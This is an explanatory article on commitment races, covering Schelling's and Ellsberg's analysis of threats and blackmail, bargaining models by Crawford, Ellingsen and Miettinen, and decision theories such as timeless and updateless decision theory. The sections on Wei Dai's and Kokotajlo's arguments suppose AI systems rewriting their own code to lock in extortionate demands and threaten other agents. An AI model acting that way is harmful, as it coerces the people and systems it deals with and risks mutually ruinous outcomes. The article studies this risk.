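# Precommitment races and timeless decision theory

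## What makes a threat or a commitment credible?

Precommitment means binding oneself now to a later action, including one that will be against one's interest by then. A general who burns the bridge behind his own army precommits it to stand and fight. Giving up the option to retreat can help him if the enemy sees the bridge burning and decides that an army with no way back is not worth attacking. The same logic applies in wage talks, house sales, kidnappings and nuclear deterrence, where one side limits its own options and the other side learns of this and chooses the best option it has left.

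Usually both sides can bind themselves to a course of action, so each wants to do it first, and the result is a commitment race. Economists and military strategists worked out much of the logic of binding oneself in the 1950s. Around 2009, a different group of writers approached it through decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. They proposed theories under which an agent sticks to a good plan without any binding. Some of them hoped that such an agent would be a poor target for extortion, meaning threats that people would make only in the hope of a concession. They disagree about what happens when the threatener ignores the victim's theory. The dispute builds on the older question of why anyone should believe a threat that would hurt the person who carries it out.

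### Payoffs and equilibrium in Chicken

Game theorists describe such situations with payoffs. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, including everything the player cares about, such as money, pain or revenge. Payoffs also rank gambles, so a player who values one outcome at 5 and another at −1 is indifferent between an even chance of either and a certain outcome worth 2.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other on a narrow road, and each can go straight or swerve. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the driver named on the left.

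| | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Driver goes straight | −100, −100 | 5, −1 |
| Driver swerves | −1, 5 | 0, 0 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the other driver goes straight, the best response is to swerve, which gives −1 instead of −100, and if the other driver swerves, it is to go straight, which gives 5 instead of 0. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no player can gain by changing only their own choice. John Nash suggested this equilibrium in 1951 as a general solution for games (Myerson 2009, *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*).

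Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and a third in which both drivers randomize. If the other driver goes straight with probability *p*, going straight yields −100*p* + 5(1 − *p*) on average and swerving yields −*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 5/104, a little under 5 percent. When both drivers go straight with that probability, each has an expected payoff of about −0.05, and they crash about once in 430 meetings.

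The drivers do much better if a shared fair coin decides who swerves. Each gets 5 half the time and −1 half the time, for an average of 2. The driver who loses the toss has no reason to cheat, since he knows the other is about to go straight. But both drivers must first agree to use the coin, and each would rather have the 5 for certain.

One way to make a commitment to drive straight credible is to give up the ability to swerve. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that if one driver speeds up until he cannot stop, and the other realizes it, the other has to yield. In a game like this, committing oneself amounts to moving first. But the committed driver gains only through what the other driver believes. If the other driver never notices the commitment, or has made the same one, both get −100.

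### A threat that nobody would carry out

Unlike the driver who cannot stop, who has fixed what he will do, a threatener fixes how he will react to what somebody else does. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) defined a threat as an assertion that one will respond to some event in a way one would plainly prefer not to if it happened. His example is a person who threatens to blow up everyone present, himself included, unless the listener closes a window. The listener knows he won't do it unless he has somehow left himself no choice. Schelling suggested calling it a "warning" if the speaker would want to act anyway. On his account, a landowner who says he will call the police on a trespasser is only warning him, while one who says he will shoot is making a threat.

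The blackmail game models the problem with numerical payoffs. The blackmailer first chooses whether to threaten the victim. If threatened, the victim pays or refuses, and after a refusal the blackmailer decides whether to carry out the threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions that make extortion feasible, uses the same order of moves.

| What happens | Blackmailer | Victim |
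|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the victim pays | 2 | −2 |
| Threat, the victim refuses, the blackmailer carries it out | −1 | −5 |
| Threat, the victim refuses, the blackmailer lets it drop | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the blackmailer plans to threaten and to carry out the threat after any refusal, and the victim plans to pay. This is a Nash equilibrium because the victim does better by paying (−2) than by refusing (−5), and the blackmailer already gets 2, the most the game offers him. But the equilibrium depends on a threat that the blackmailer would never want to carry out. Once the victim has refused, he can't get the money either way, and he would lose 1 by carrying out the threat and nothing by dropping it.

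Reinhard Selten, a German economist, introduced a stricter test in 1965 that rules such plans out. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' plans are best responses from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Such an equilibrium contains no plan that an agent would abandon when the time came. Applying the test starts at the end of the game, where the blackmailer would drop the threat after a refusal. The victim can work this out and refuses, so the blackmailer gains nothing from the threat.

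If the blackmailer loses his last choice, so that the threat is carried out automatically after a refusal, the victim must choose between −2 for paying and −5 for refusing, and pays. Losing the option gains the blackmailer 2, so he would give up to 2 for a reliable way to lose it. He also never has to carry out the threat, provided the victim understands the situation. Schelling noted in the 1956 essay that the more certain the threatener is to follow through, the less likely he is to have to.

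The binding need not be perfect. If the victim thinks the blackmailer will carry out the threat with probability *p*, the victim loses 5*p* on average by refusing and 2 by paying, and so pays once *p* exceeds 40 percent. Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) applies this kind of threshold to nuclear deterrence. Its "critical risk" is the likelihood of an American first strike at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking and waiting. The blackmailer faces a threshold too. Once bound, he can't back out and loses 1 if the victim refuses, so binding himself leaves him worse off on average if the chance of payment is below one in three.

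### How threateners get themselves believed

Daniel Ellsberg had discussed the blackmailer's problem in a 1959 lecture. His game has the same structure as the one above: the victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can accept resistance or punish it. In the printed version, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) observed that threats are usually implausible because carrying them out would hurt the threatener or be irrational. He listed four ways around this: bind oneself irrevocably, stake something that one forfeits by not carrying out the threat, make the victim unsure of what would be rational, or appear irrational (or actually be irrational, as with Hitler).

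All four methods work with the numbers in the blackmail game. Binding removes the blackmailer's option of letting the matter drop. A forfeit makes him prefer to carry out the threat, because he would lose 1 by doing so but owe a third party 3 if he relented. Uncertainty and apparent madness leave his options unchanged but raise the victim's estimate of the chance that he will carry out the threat, which only has to exceed 40 percent.

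A small doubt about whether a threat is a bluff can be enough to make it work. InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), a reprint of Tim Harford's column on Ellsberg's lecture, describes an elderly woman who walked into a bank in December 1958, set down a glass of clear liquid and passed the teller a note saying it was acid. A cool-headed teller might have refused, since throwing acid would have gained the woman nothing and lengthened her sentence, but this one gave her a bagful of money. When police arrested her at a later robbery, the glass held tap water. Harford adds that tellers lose little by complying, because the money isn't theirs, and that the woman had already shown she was unusual by trying to rob a bank.

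Bargainers can make a commitment credible by arranging to forfeit something if they back down, usually their reputation. Schelling's 1956 essay describes union officials who stir up their members before a wage negotiation, until the members think anyone who settles for much less than $2 an hour is incompetent. If management meant to offer $1.60, it now faces negotiators who would lose their posts by accepting. The officials are less free to concede, which strengthens their bargaining position. The tactic needs an audience, so an opponent who sees it coming may insist on secret talks.

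A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the victim. The game theorists Luce and Raiffa assumed otherwise in their account of threats, but Schelling rejected that assumption, as does the political scientist Branislav Slantchev in *National Security Strategy* (2014). The blackmail game supports Schelling and Slantchev. Suppose the blackmailer would lose 50 by carrying out the threat, instead of 1. That is ten times what the victim would lose, but if the blackmailer has truly bound himself, the victim still faces −2 or −5, and still pays. The larger loss does make it harder to convince the victim that the binding is real, and it makes any mistake far more harmful.

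The victim can use the same tools. If he has visibly bound himself to refuse, the blackmailer gets 0 by making no threat and −1 by making one that he would be bound to carry out. Schelling's examples include traffic tickets with printed numbers that nobody can erase. Once the officer has written down the licence number, the driver gains nothing by threatening him. Schelling also suggested a law, though he admitted it was perhaps impractical, that would immediately confine a kidnapped person's friends and relatives so that the kidnapper had nobody to bargain with. These defences have to be in place before the threatener commits himself. If the victim commits to refusing only afterwards, the blackmailer gets −1 and the victim gets −5.

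### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, two players have ten dollars to divide. One proposes a split, and the other accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. If both care only about the money, a responder offered one cent does better by taking it, so the only credible plan is to accept any positive offer, and the proposer can keep $9.99.

The plan "refuse anything under nine dollars" would benefit the responder greatly if the proposer believed it, since the proposer's best reply is to offer nine dollars and keep one. But without a binding commitment, the plan is no more credible than the blackmailer's threat, because a responder who was actually offered two dollars would take it. Every possible division of the ten dollars is a Nash equilibrium, since for any share, the responder could plan to refuse less and the proposer could plan to offer exactly that.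 Subgame perfection rules out nearly all of these equilibria.

Schelling's example of a house sale shows what a binding commitment might look like. A buyer values a house at $20,000, and the seller knows it, but the buyer would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher achieves nothing, since both know that he would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He would therefore walk away, and he can prove it by showing the seller the contract. The seller then accepts $16,000 if that is better than no sale.

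The seller's only recourse is to find the third party and offer him a modest sum to release the buyer, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The buyer can guard against this by betting with so many people that nobody could gather them all to negotiate. Schelling acknowledged that the case is artificial. Whether a person can bind himself depends on the law, on who the parties are and on what they can prove to each other, and there is no reason to expect both sides to be equally able to do it.

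### Why a causal agent would pay to bind itself

An agent that follows causal decision theory tends to reason backward from the end of a game, because it chooses the act with the best expected effects and takes as fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Once a victim has refused a blackmailer who reasons this way, carrying out the threat can't change the refusal, so he drops the threat.

The same habit can be fatal to an agent who threatens nobody. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. The driver is perfectly selfish and extremely good at reading faces. He will take the traveller to town if he can expect $100 from a cash machine on arrival. In Yudkowsky's post *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009), the traveller is an ideal game theorist who follows standard causal decision theory.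 He agrees to pay, but he knows that once he is in town, paying will bring him nothing. The driver reads this in his face and drives off.

If the traveller had a device that would force him to pay on arrival, he should switch it on even under causal decision theory, because doing so would cause the driver to take him along. If he values his life at a million dollars, the device would be worth up to $999,900 to him. Without it, he can't keep a promise to pay, so the driver also misses out on $100.

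*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) takes a similar case from the philosopher Edward McClennen. Row moves first and can be trusting or guarded; Column moves second and can be fair or grasping (the labels are added here). If Row is trusting, fairness gives Row 4 and Column 3, and grasping gives Row 1 and Column 4. If Row is guarded, fairness gives Row 3 and Column 1, and grasping gives each of them 2. Column does better by grasping whatever Row does. Row foresees this and stays guarded, so each gets 2. If Column could bind itself to be fair, Row would be trusting and Column would get 3 instead of 2, so the binding is worth up to 1 to Column.

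Newcomb's Problem split decision theorists into rival camps. A predictor that has never been wrong puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects a person to take only that box. If it expects the person to also take an open box containing $1,000, it leaves the closed box empty. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes, since their contents are already settled, and gets $1,000. Defenders of the theory answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality. But as Yudkowsky points out, even they should agree that anyone who can make an irrevocable resolution before the prediction should resolve to take only the closed box.

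Yudkowsky concludes that a causal agent able to rewrite itself would, on a large class of problems, choose to imitate a different kind of agent. In his own proposal, timeless decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the policy (a rule for what to do after each possible observation) that looks best before it considers any observations, and then follows it. Under either theory, the traveller pays the $100 in town even though nothing forces him to, and the driver takes him along because the driver can see that he will pay.

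## How does a race to commit first arise?

An agent that follows causal decision theory will give something up for a way to bind itself when the other side has no way to do the same. If both sides can bind themselves, each wants to do so before the other does.

Wei Dai raised the problem in July 2009, in the comments under a post about Schelling on LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI. The commenters were discussing AI systems that can prove to each other what source code they run. Suppose one system can send such a proof and the receiver can't credibly deny having received it. Wei Dai pointed out that the sender should then rewrite its code to commit itself to an unfair deal in its favour, and prove the new code before the other system does the same. The first system to prove its commitment wins, because the other has no choice but to accept.

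If two systems have ten dollars to divide, the first might prove that it will refuse any share below $9.99. The second can then have one cent or nothing, so it takes the cent. To commit himself, Schelling's house buyer needed an enforceable contract and somebody to bet with, but a program would only need to edit itself. If both systems rewrite themselves before either proof arrives, each faces another that will take no less than $9.99, and neither gets anything.

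Yudkowsky replied that the first system wins only against an opponent that follows standard causal decision theory. He thought the example showed a weakness in that theory, because two selfish agents who follow it and can both precommit will generally end up sabotaging each other. He considered this reason enough to reject the theory, even for someone who never expects to face Newcomb's Problem. Wei Dai asked what should replace it, and said he would stick with causal decision theory until Yudkowsky published his alternative. Another commenter noted that the tactic is pointless if a system already knows that most others will refuse an unfair deal, even when refusing ruins them.

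### Bullies and cowards

Ten years later Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher concerned with risks from advanced AI, turned the worry into a general argument in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He called his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", but added a year later that he thought the problem was one of the most important to work on.

Kokotajlo's argument is about "consequentialists", by which he means agents who choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their present options came about. If a blackmailer has built a machine that will punish refusal, such an agent compares paying with being punished. It doesn't matter to the agent that the blackmailer built the machine to extort money from it. Kokotajlo wants to exclude looser definitions under which "I obeyed the moral law" counts as a consequence, because they would make everyone a consequentialist.

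Kokotajlo calls agents of this kind bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. He also calls them cowards, because they adapt to whatever incentives others set for them and so give in to credible threats. A concern for reputation can restrain both tendencies. Even a consequentialist child won't hand over lunch money if doing so invites a year of further demands. But sometimes the stakes are too high, or the effects on reputation too weak, for this to help. Repetition doesn't guarantee fairness either. Kokotajlo cites the folk theorem, a result about games that the same players repeat indefinitely. If the players are patient enough, almost any division, even a very lopsided one, can be an equilibrium so long as each player gets more than the others could hold him down to.

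Every consequentialist is both a bully and a coward, in that it will pressure anyone it expects to give in, and will itself give in to anyone who has already committed. When two consequentialists play Chicken, make threats or divide a pie, the outcome therefore depends on who commits first, and the one who does so does well.

Kokotajlo warns that "first" refers to what an agent has learned about the others by the time it chooses, not to clock time. Suppose one driver in Chicken throws out his steering wheel at noon without looking, and the other looks at noon and decides a minute later. The second driver yields because a consequentialist gives way to every commitment it has learned of. He would also have yielded if he had decided at eleven and had somehow known then what the first driver would do.

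An agent that always makes its best response to what it knows has a reason to commit while it still knows little about its opponent. If it learns that the opponent has already committed, its best response is to yield, and it will. If it had committed before looking, the opponent would have yielded on learning of the commitment. But the agent also has a reason to wait, because knowing more would help it make a better commitment. Kokotajlo expects agents to weigh these considerations and commit much sooner than would be best for them all.

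He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to seize the larger part of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass to the other player. Both do well if they let the pot grow for many turns. But each would rather seize it one turn before the other does, and players who reason backward from the last turn seize it on the first. In a commitment race, the agents' knowledge of the world and of each other grows in place of the pot, and each has a reason to cut that growth short.

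One result is that agents commit without knowing each other's commitments and lock in something terrible for both, as when two drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. This can happen even to agents with decent motives, for instance if each commits to punish bullying but they disagree about what counts as bullying. Kokotajlo answers the objection that no intelligent agent would make such a foolish commitment by arguing that the race pushes agents to commit before they have become intelligent in the relevant way.

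### Why AI systems might commit more easily than people

Kokotajlo doubts that brutal threats and costly fights will be rare among AI systems just because they are fairly rare among people today. A program that can change its own code may be able to acquire a lifelong, unshakeable resolve on a whim, which a person can't do. It may also convince others of its commitment much more easily, particularly if they can inspect or predict its reasoning. Some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people. Reputation may also restrain them less, partly because more devastating threats leave less chance of facing consequences later, and partly because a system may not believe that it lives among powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. People do still make brutal threats and fight ruinous wars, especially where no authority stands above them, and Kokotajlo wants AI systems to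 do so less often.

He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. If she could have credibly committed to anything she liked, this could have ended very badly. Similarly, when he first heard of updateless reasoning, he resolved to follow it from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

That story is relevant to updateless decision theory, the remedy that Yudkowsky and Wei Dai had in mind. An updateless agent settles its whole policy in advance, so Kokotajlo compares adopting the theory to making a large number of commitments at once. A consequentialist therefore has a strong incentive to become updateless as soon as possible. But no real agent can work out in advance everything that follows from what it knows. It must decide how long to think about game theory, and about what other agents'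 programs will do, before it fixes its policy, so it again faces pressure to stop thinking too soon. Kokotajlo expects this pressure to be greatest in acausal bargaining, where agents who never communicate settle on terms by reasoning about each other. Many others may then be basing their decisions on an agent's thoughts as it has them, so it cannot bluff.

The argument shows that agents have an incentive to commit first, but gives little indication of how often this will lead to bad outcomes. Some critics reply that capable agents would hesitate to commit, because doing so gives up flexibility that is useful in an uncertain world. The harm from a race depends on the payoffs and on what the agents believe about each other, which a small game can make precise.

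### The race as a game about timing

Suppose each of the two drivers in Chicken can choose when to decide. A driver who commits early throws out his steering wheel without looking at the other car. A driver who waits looks first, and swerves if he sees that the other has committed. If both wait, they have time to flip a fair coin to decide who swerves, which gives each an average payoff of 2.

| | Other driver commits early | Other driver waits |
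|---|---|---|
| Driver commits early | −100, −100 | 5, −1 |
| Driver waits | −1, 5 | 2, 2 |

This is Chicken again, one step earlier. The drivers would like to wait and toss the coin, but mutual waiting isn't an equilibrium, because a driver who expects the other to wait gains 3 by committing early. As before, there are two equilibria in which one driver commits and the other yields. These waste nothing, since 5 and −1 add up to the same total as 2 and 2, but they transfer 3 from the driver who yields to the one who commits.

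In another equilibrium, both drivers randomize. If the other driver commits early with probability *p*, committing early yields −100*p* + 5(1 − *p*) on average, and waiting yields −*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 1/34, or about 3 percent. Each driver then expects about 1.91, slightly less than the 2 they would get if both always waited, and they crash on average once in 1,156 meetings. Yudkowsky's prediction that causal agents with precommitment options will generally sabotage each other doesn't hold in this equilibrium.

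The drivers do worse if they commit more often. If each commits early with probability *p*, each expects a payoff of 2 − 102*p*². At 14 percent, they lose the whole benefit of the coin and expect about zero. At 50 percent, each expects −23.5.

Two drivers could easily both commit early by misjudging each other. A driver should commit early if he thinks the chance that the other will do so is below 1 in 34, and wait if he thinks it is higher. Suppose each puts the chance at 1 percent. Committing early then seems to be worth 3.95 and waiting only 1.97, so both commit and get −100. Had each put the chance at 10 percent, both would have waited and got 2. Both estimates are wrong, but the drivers who overestimate the chance do far better than those who underestimate it.

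Accurate judgment matters more when the stakes are higher. If the payoff from a crash were −1,000 for each driver instead of −100, the equilibrium chance of committing early would fall to 0.3 percent and each would expect about 1.99, so the race would do even less harm. But drivers who still committed half the time would expect −248.5. The race does little harm to agents who know each other's habits, because a worse catastrophe makes them more careful. Agents who don't know each other lack this protection, and Kokotajlo argues that the race rewards committing before learning much about the other side, when estimates are likely to be at their worst.

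### Crawford's bargainers

In Chicken, the loss from a crash is far larger than the gain from winning. In ordinary bargaining, the parties usually lose only what they could have shared if they fail to agree, which makes them bolder. Schelling argued that two bargainers who each commit without knowing of the other's commitment may make demands that can't both be met. Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) formalized this argument.

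In Crawford's model, two bargainers decide at the same time whether to attempt a commitment and what share to demand. Each then privately learns how large a penalty he would suffer for backing down. If the demands add up to more than there is, each chooses whether to stick to his own or give way, and if both stick, both get nothing. A bargainer who has attempted to commit may therefore find that he can still retreat with little penalty, unlike the driver with no steering wheel. Crawford began with penalties that could take any value in a range, but the mathematics proved intractable, so he worked mainly with penalties that are either zero or too large for anyone to accept.

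His main result is that every equilibrium carries some chance of disagreement if high costs are unlikely enough, but if they are likely, there are usually equilibria in which the bargainers always agree. One might have expected firmer commitments to produce more deadlock.

The reason is easiest to see in a close variant of the model in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011). If both bargainers back down in this variant, each gets what the other offered plus half of what is left. Suppose both have been demanding 50 percent of the pie, and one considers demanding 60 percent. What she gets depends on which of them turns out to lose a lot by backing down.

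| Who is stuck | Her share | Likelihood if each is stuck 20% of the time | Likelihood if each is stuck 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only she is | 60% | 16% | 24% |
| Both are | 0 | 4% | 36% |
| Only the other is | 50% | 16% | 24% |
| Neither is | 55% | 64% | 16% |

If each bargainer has a 20 percent chance of being unable to back down, the higher demand gets her 52.8 percent of the pie on average, so she makes it and the peaceful arrangement breaks down. If the chance is 60 percent, the higher demand gets her only 35.2 percent on average, so she keeps her demand at 50 percent. Bargainers who probably won't be able to back down have good reason to avoid a clash.

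Dutta proves that whenever the chance of a high cost is below one half, every equilibrium involves some disagreement. For any chance *q*, he also constructs an equilibrium in which each bargainer demands a share of (1 + *q*)/2 and they deadlock with probability *q*². With *q* at 20 percent, both demand 60 percent of the pie and deadlock 4 percent of the time. With *q* at 90 percent, both demand 95 percent and deadlock 81 percent of the time, and each expects less than a tenth of the pie. So when a high cost is likely, the bargainers can avoid disagreement but may not, and in this aggressive equilibrium they lose far more than when a high cost is unlikely.

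### Why Ellingsen and Miettinen predict more conflict

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, changed two of Crawford's assumptions and found no peaceful equilibrium. In their model, attempting a commitment costs a small amount. The attempt succeeds with a fixed probability *q*, whatever the bargainer demanded, and if it fails he remains flexible. If *q* is below 1 and the cost is low enough, the only remaining outcome is that both bargainers try to claim the entire pie and deadlock with probability *q*².

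The proof eliminates options that are worse than some other option whatever the opponent does. Suppose two flexible bargainers would split the pie evenly.

1. Committing to half or less is a waste of money. A flexible bargainer already gets half from a flexible opponent, and against a greedy one, holding out for half only produces deadlock.

2. What remains is to stay flexible or to demand more than half. Any two demands above half clash, so a demand for 70 percent deadlocks just as surely as a demand for everything, and wins less when the opponent turns out to be flexible. A bargainer who commits at all should therefore claim the whole pie.

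3. Against a flexible opponent, claiming everything gains *q*/2 of the pie on average compared with staying flexible. Against an opponent who also claims everything, it gains *q*(1 − *q*)/2, because the opponent's attempt may fail. If the cost of the attempt is below that smaller figure, claiming everything is better in both cases.

With *q* at 90 percent, the smaller figure is 4.5 percent of the pie. If an attempt costs less than that, both bargainers make one, and they destroy the pie 81 percent of the time. Each expects 9.5 percent of the pie, minus the cost of the attempt. If both had stayed flexible, each would have gotten 50 percent. Unlike the drivers, each knows exactly how the other will behave, and neither can do better by changing only their own behavior.

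The bargainers have less to lose from a clash than the drivers do. A driver who meets a committed opponent loses 1 by swerving or 100 by crashing, so he has good reason to swerve. A bargainer whose opponent has claimed the whole pie gets nothing whether he yields or deadlocks, so he may as well try to commit too, in case the opponent's attempt fails. *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, Miettinen's 2022 survey of these models, traces the idea to the economist Frederik Zeuthen, who argued in 1930 that a party with less to lose from conflict will be more willing to insist.

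If commitments never fail, the third step no longer holds. When an opponent is certain to have committed to claiming everything, attempting to do the same gains nothing and has a cost, so it's better to stay flexible. Two outcomes are therefore possible in which one side takes the whole pie, as when one driver in a game of chicken goes straight and the other swerves. In a third, both sides randomize. If an attempt costs 1 percent of the pie, each claims everything 98 percent of the time, they deadlock 96 percent of the time, and each expects 1 percent. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) concluded in an earlier paper, *Disagreement and Authority*, that the only alternative to costly conflict under such conditions is a relationship in which one side has all the authority.

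Miettinen explains that if commitments are free, certain and permanent, any agreement that was an equilibrium without commitments remains one with them, since each side can commit to exactly its agreed share. If committing has even the smallest cost, those modest commitments are no longer worth making, and the peaceful agreement is no longer an equilibrium.

### How much the answer depends on the model

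Dutta objects to the assumption that an attempt to commit has a fixed chance of success. Angry supporters, for example, could force a negotiator to stick to a demand, but it's hard to think of anything that would force him to back down whatever the other side did. Suppose both negotiators have demanded everything and both find that they can back down without penalty. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, both become flexible and split what they are bargaining over. But a negotiator who sees his opponent about to give way has good reason to stand firm.

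He therefore lets the costs of backing down vary continuously, and both sides learn them, with a little noise, before deciding whether to retreat. His example is the Indian activist Anna Hazare, whose movement and the government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill. Neither could know in advance how the public would react. Then rallies and opinion polls showed that Hazare had far more supporters to disappoint than the government did, and the government backed down.

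Under these assumptions, a greedier demand also makes the other side more likely to stand firm, because that side would keep less by conceding. Dutta finds that this rules out disagreement entirely when both sides face the same uncertain cost, and also when their costs are independent, provided that high costs are at least as likely as under a uniform distribution. The near-certain deadlock in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model thus comes largely from treating the strength of a commitment as unrelated to the size of the demand. That assumption may fit labour leaders and governments poorly, but it seems to fit a program that rewrites itself better, since the edit would bind equally well whatever the program demanded. Such an edit would also rarely fail, however.

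The outcome also depends on how long commitments last. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) find in *Tough negotiations* that when commitments wear off at random and negotiators can make new ones, both sides still begin with incompatible demands but reach agreement once one side's commitment has lapsed. They then lose time rather than everything they were bargaining over, and the faster commitments wear off, the more equal the final terms are. The permanent commitments that Kokotajlo fears from self-modifying AI would remove this route to agreement.

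People seem to exploit commitment less than the models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlass and Miettinen (2025) ran an experiment based on the ultimatum game in which responders could bind themselves in advance to reject low offers. When only the responder can commit, they face the same incentives as an ordinary proposer and in theory should take nearly everything. The responders did use this power, but they demanded less than the theory predicted and less than proposers with the same advantage do.

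## When does committing first pay, and when can it be exploited?

In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out his steering wheel gains nothing if the other driver notices too late to swerve. Ordinary drivers have to see the commitment before they can respond to it, but an agent that can predict the commitment may respond before it happens.

### How likely must the other driver be to notice?

Suppose both drivers expect to toss the shared coin, which gives each an average of 2, but one commits to going straight instead. With probability *r*, the other driver sees this and swerves, and the committed driver gets 5. Otherwise, the other driver follows the coin, which sends him straight half the time, so the committed driver is equally likely to get 5 or −100, an average of −47.5.

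His expected payoff is therefore 5*r* − 47.5(1 − *r*), which is more than 2 only if *r* is above about 0.94. If the other driver notices nine commitments in ten, his expected payoff from committing is −0.25, so even a fairly conspicuous commitment would be a mistake. If each driver's payoff from a crash were −1,000 instead of −100, *r* would have to be above 0.994.

The threshold depends heavily on what the other driver does when he doesn't see a commitment. Without a coin, the drivers might randomize as in the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, where each goes straight less than 5 percent of the time. Against such a driver, going straight and swerving have the same expected value, so a commitment he misses does no harm, and any chance that he notices it makes committing worthwhile. The coin makes an unseen commitment dangerous because it gives the other driver a reason to go straight with confidence.

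A committed driver can't rely on the other driver becoming suspicious and ignoring the coin. Suppose the other driver notices 95 percent of commitments, has seen none, and is assigned by the coin to go straight. Going straight is still his best choice if he puts the chance of a hidden commitment below 5/104. Because he would have noticed most commitments, seeing none lowers his estimate of that chance, and he should distrust the coin only if he thought beforehand that a commitment was more likely than not.

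### Bagwell's objection

These numbers suggest that a very reliable view of a commitment is almost as good as a perfect one. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that the slightest error in observation can eliminate the advantage of moving first. His example concerns two firms. The leader chooses its output, and the follower observes this and chooses its own. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, give payoffs of this form (the labels are added here):

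| | Follower makes little | Follower makes a moderate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader makes a lot | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader makes a moderate amount | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader does better by making a moderate amount, whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and does the same, so each gets a payoff of 1. If the leader goes first and the follower sees its choice perfectly, the leader makes a lot, the follower's best reply is to make little, and the leader gets 2.

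Now suppose the follower misreads the leader's output one time in a hundred. If neither firm randomizes, the only equilibrium is the one in which both make a moderate amount and the follower ignores what it sees. It can't be an equilibrium for the leader always to make a lot. A follower who was sure of this would make little even when it seemed to see a moderate output, because it must have misread. But if the follower makes little whatever it sees, the leader gets 3 by making a moderate amount, so it won't make a lot. The same argument works if the follower misreads one time in a million.

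Bagwell's argument applies to only some commitments. It works here because the leader would rather produce a moderate amount if the follower will produce little regardless. A driver in Chicken who is sure that the other will swerve still wants to go straight, so "one goes straight, the other swerves" remains an equilibrium however poorly the other driver can see him. For the blackmailer, it depends on whether binding himself costs anything. If it is free, he has no reason not to do it. If it costs him even a little, and the victim is so sure he has done it that she would pay whatever she saw, he can save the cost by bluffing.

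### Van Damme and Hurkens' reply

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) pointed out in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on the firms not randomizing. Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium, and when errors are rare its outcome is close to the one under perfect observation.

With an error rate of 1 percent, the leader produces a large output 99 percent of the time in this equilibrium. A follower who sees a large output produces little. When the follower sees a moderate output, it is equally likely that the leader held back or that the follower misread a large output. Both replies are then equally good for the follower, and it produces little 49 percent of the time, which makes the leader indifferent between its two options. The leader's expected payoff is about 1.99, almost the full 2. It is still 1.875 at an error rate of 10 percent, but above 25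 percent this equilibrium no longer exists.

Noise therefore leaves at least two plausible outcomes, one with a first-mover advantage and one without, and theorists disagree about which to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens developed a method for choosing among equilibria, based on earlier theories by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, that selects the mixed equilibrium. Oechssler and Schlag modelled populations of players who adjust their behaviour over time. In most of their models the players can end up ignoring the signal, and often this is the only long-run result. A player who departs from that equilibrium does worse, whereas players in the mixed equilibrium are indifferent and so have no strict incentive to stay there.

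People seem to learn to use the advantage. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had economics students in Berlin play a similar game for five rounds, with a new opponent each time. The students drew numbered chips from an urn to determine whether the follower received a false report. At an error rate of 1 percent, 13 of 20 leaders made the committing move in the first round and 19 in the last. At 10 percent, the number rose from 7 to 14. That is still below the 18 that the mixed equilibrium predicts, but play was moving away from Bagwell's prediction.

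Commitment can also regain its value when the leader sometimes slips. Oechssler and Schlag cite a 1996 result by Adolph showing this, and the example of the two firms illustrates why. Suppose the leader always means to make a lot but makes a moderate amount by accident 2 percent of the time, while the follower misreads the leader's output only 1 percent of the time. When the follower sees a moderate output, a slip is about twice as likely as a misreading, so the follower should believe what it sees. The leader then has no reason to make a moderate amount on purpose, because the follower would probably notice and respond.

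A similar difficulty arises when the follower's view is perfect but looking has a cost. A follower that is sure what the leader will do won't pay to check, and the leader then has no reason to commit, because the follower won't see it. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, even a small cost of looking leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if the leader's move were hidden. But in the example with two firms, one equilibrium has the follower pay to look half the time and otherwise make little without looking, while the leader almost always makes a lot and gets its full payoff of 2. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) also finds an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment, in contests where the second mover can pay for a more precise view.

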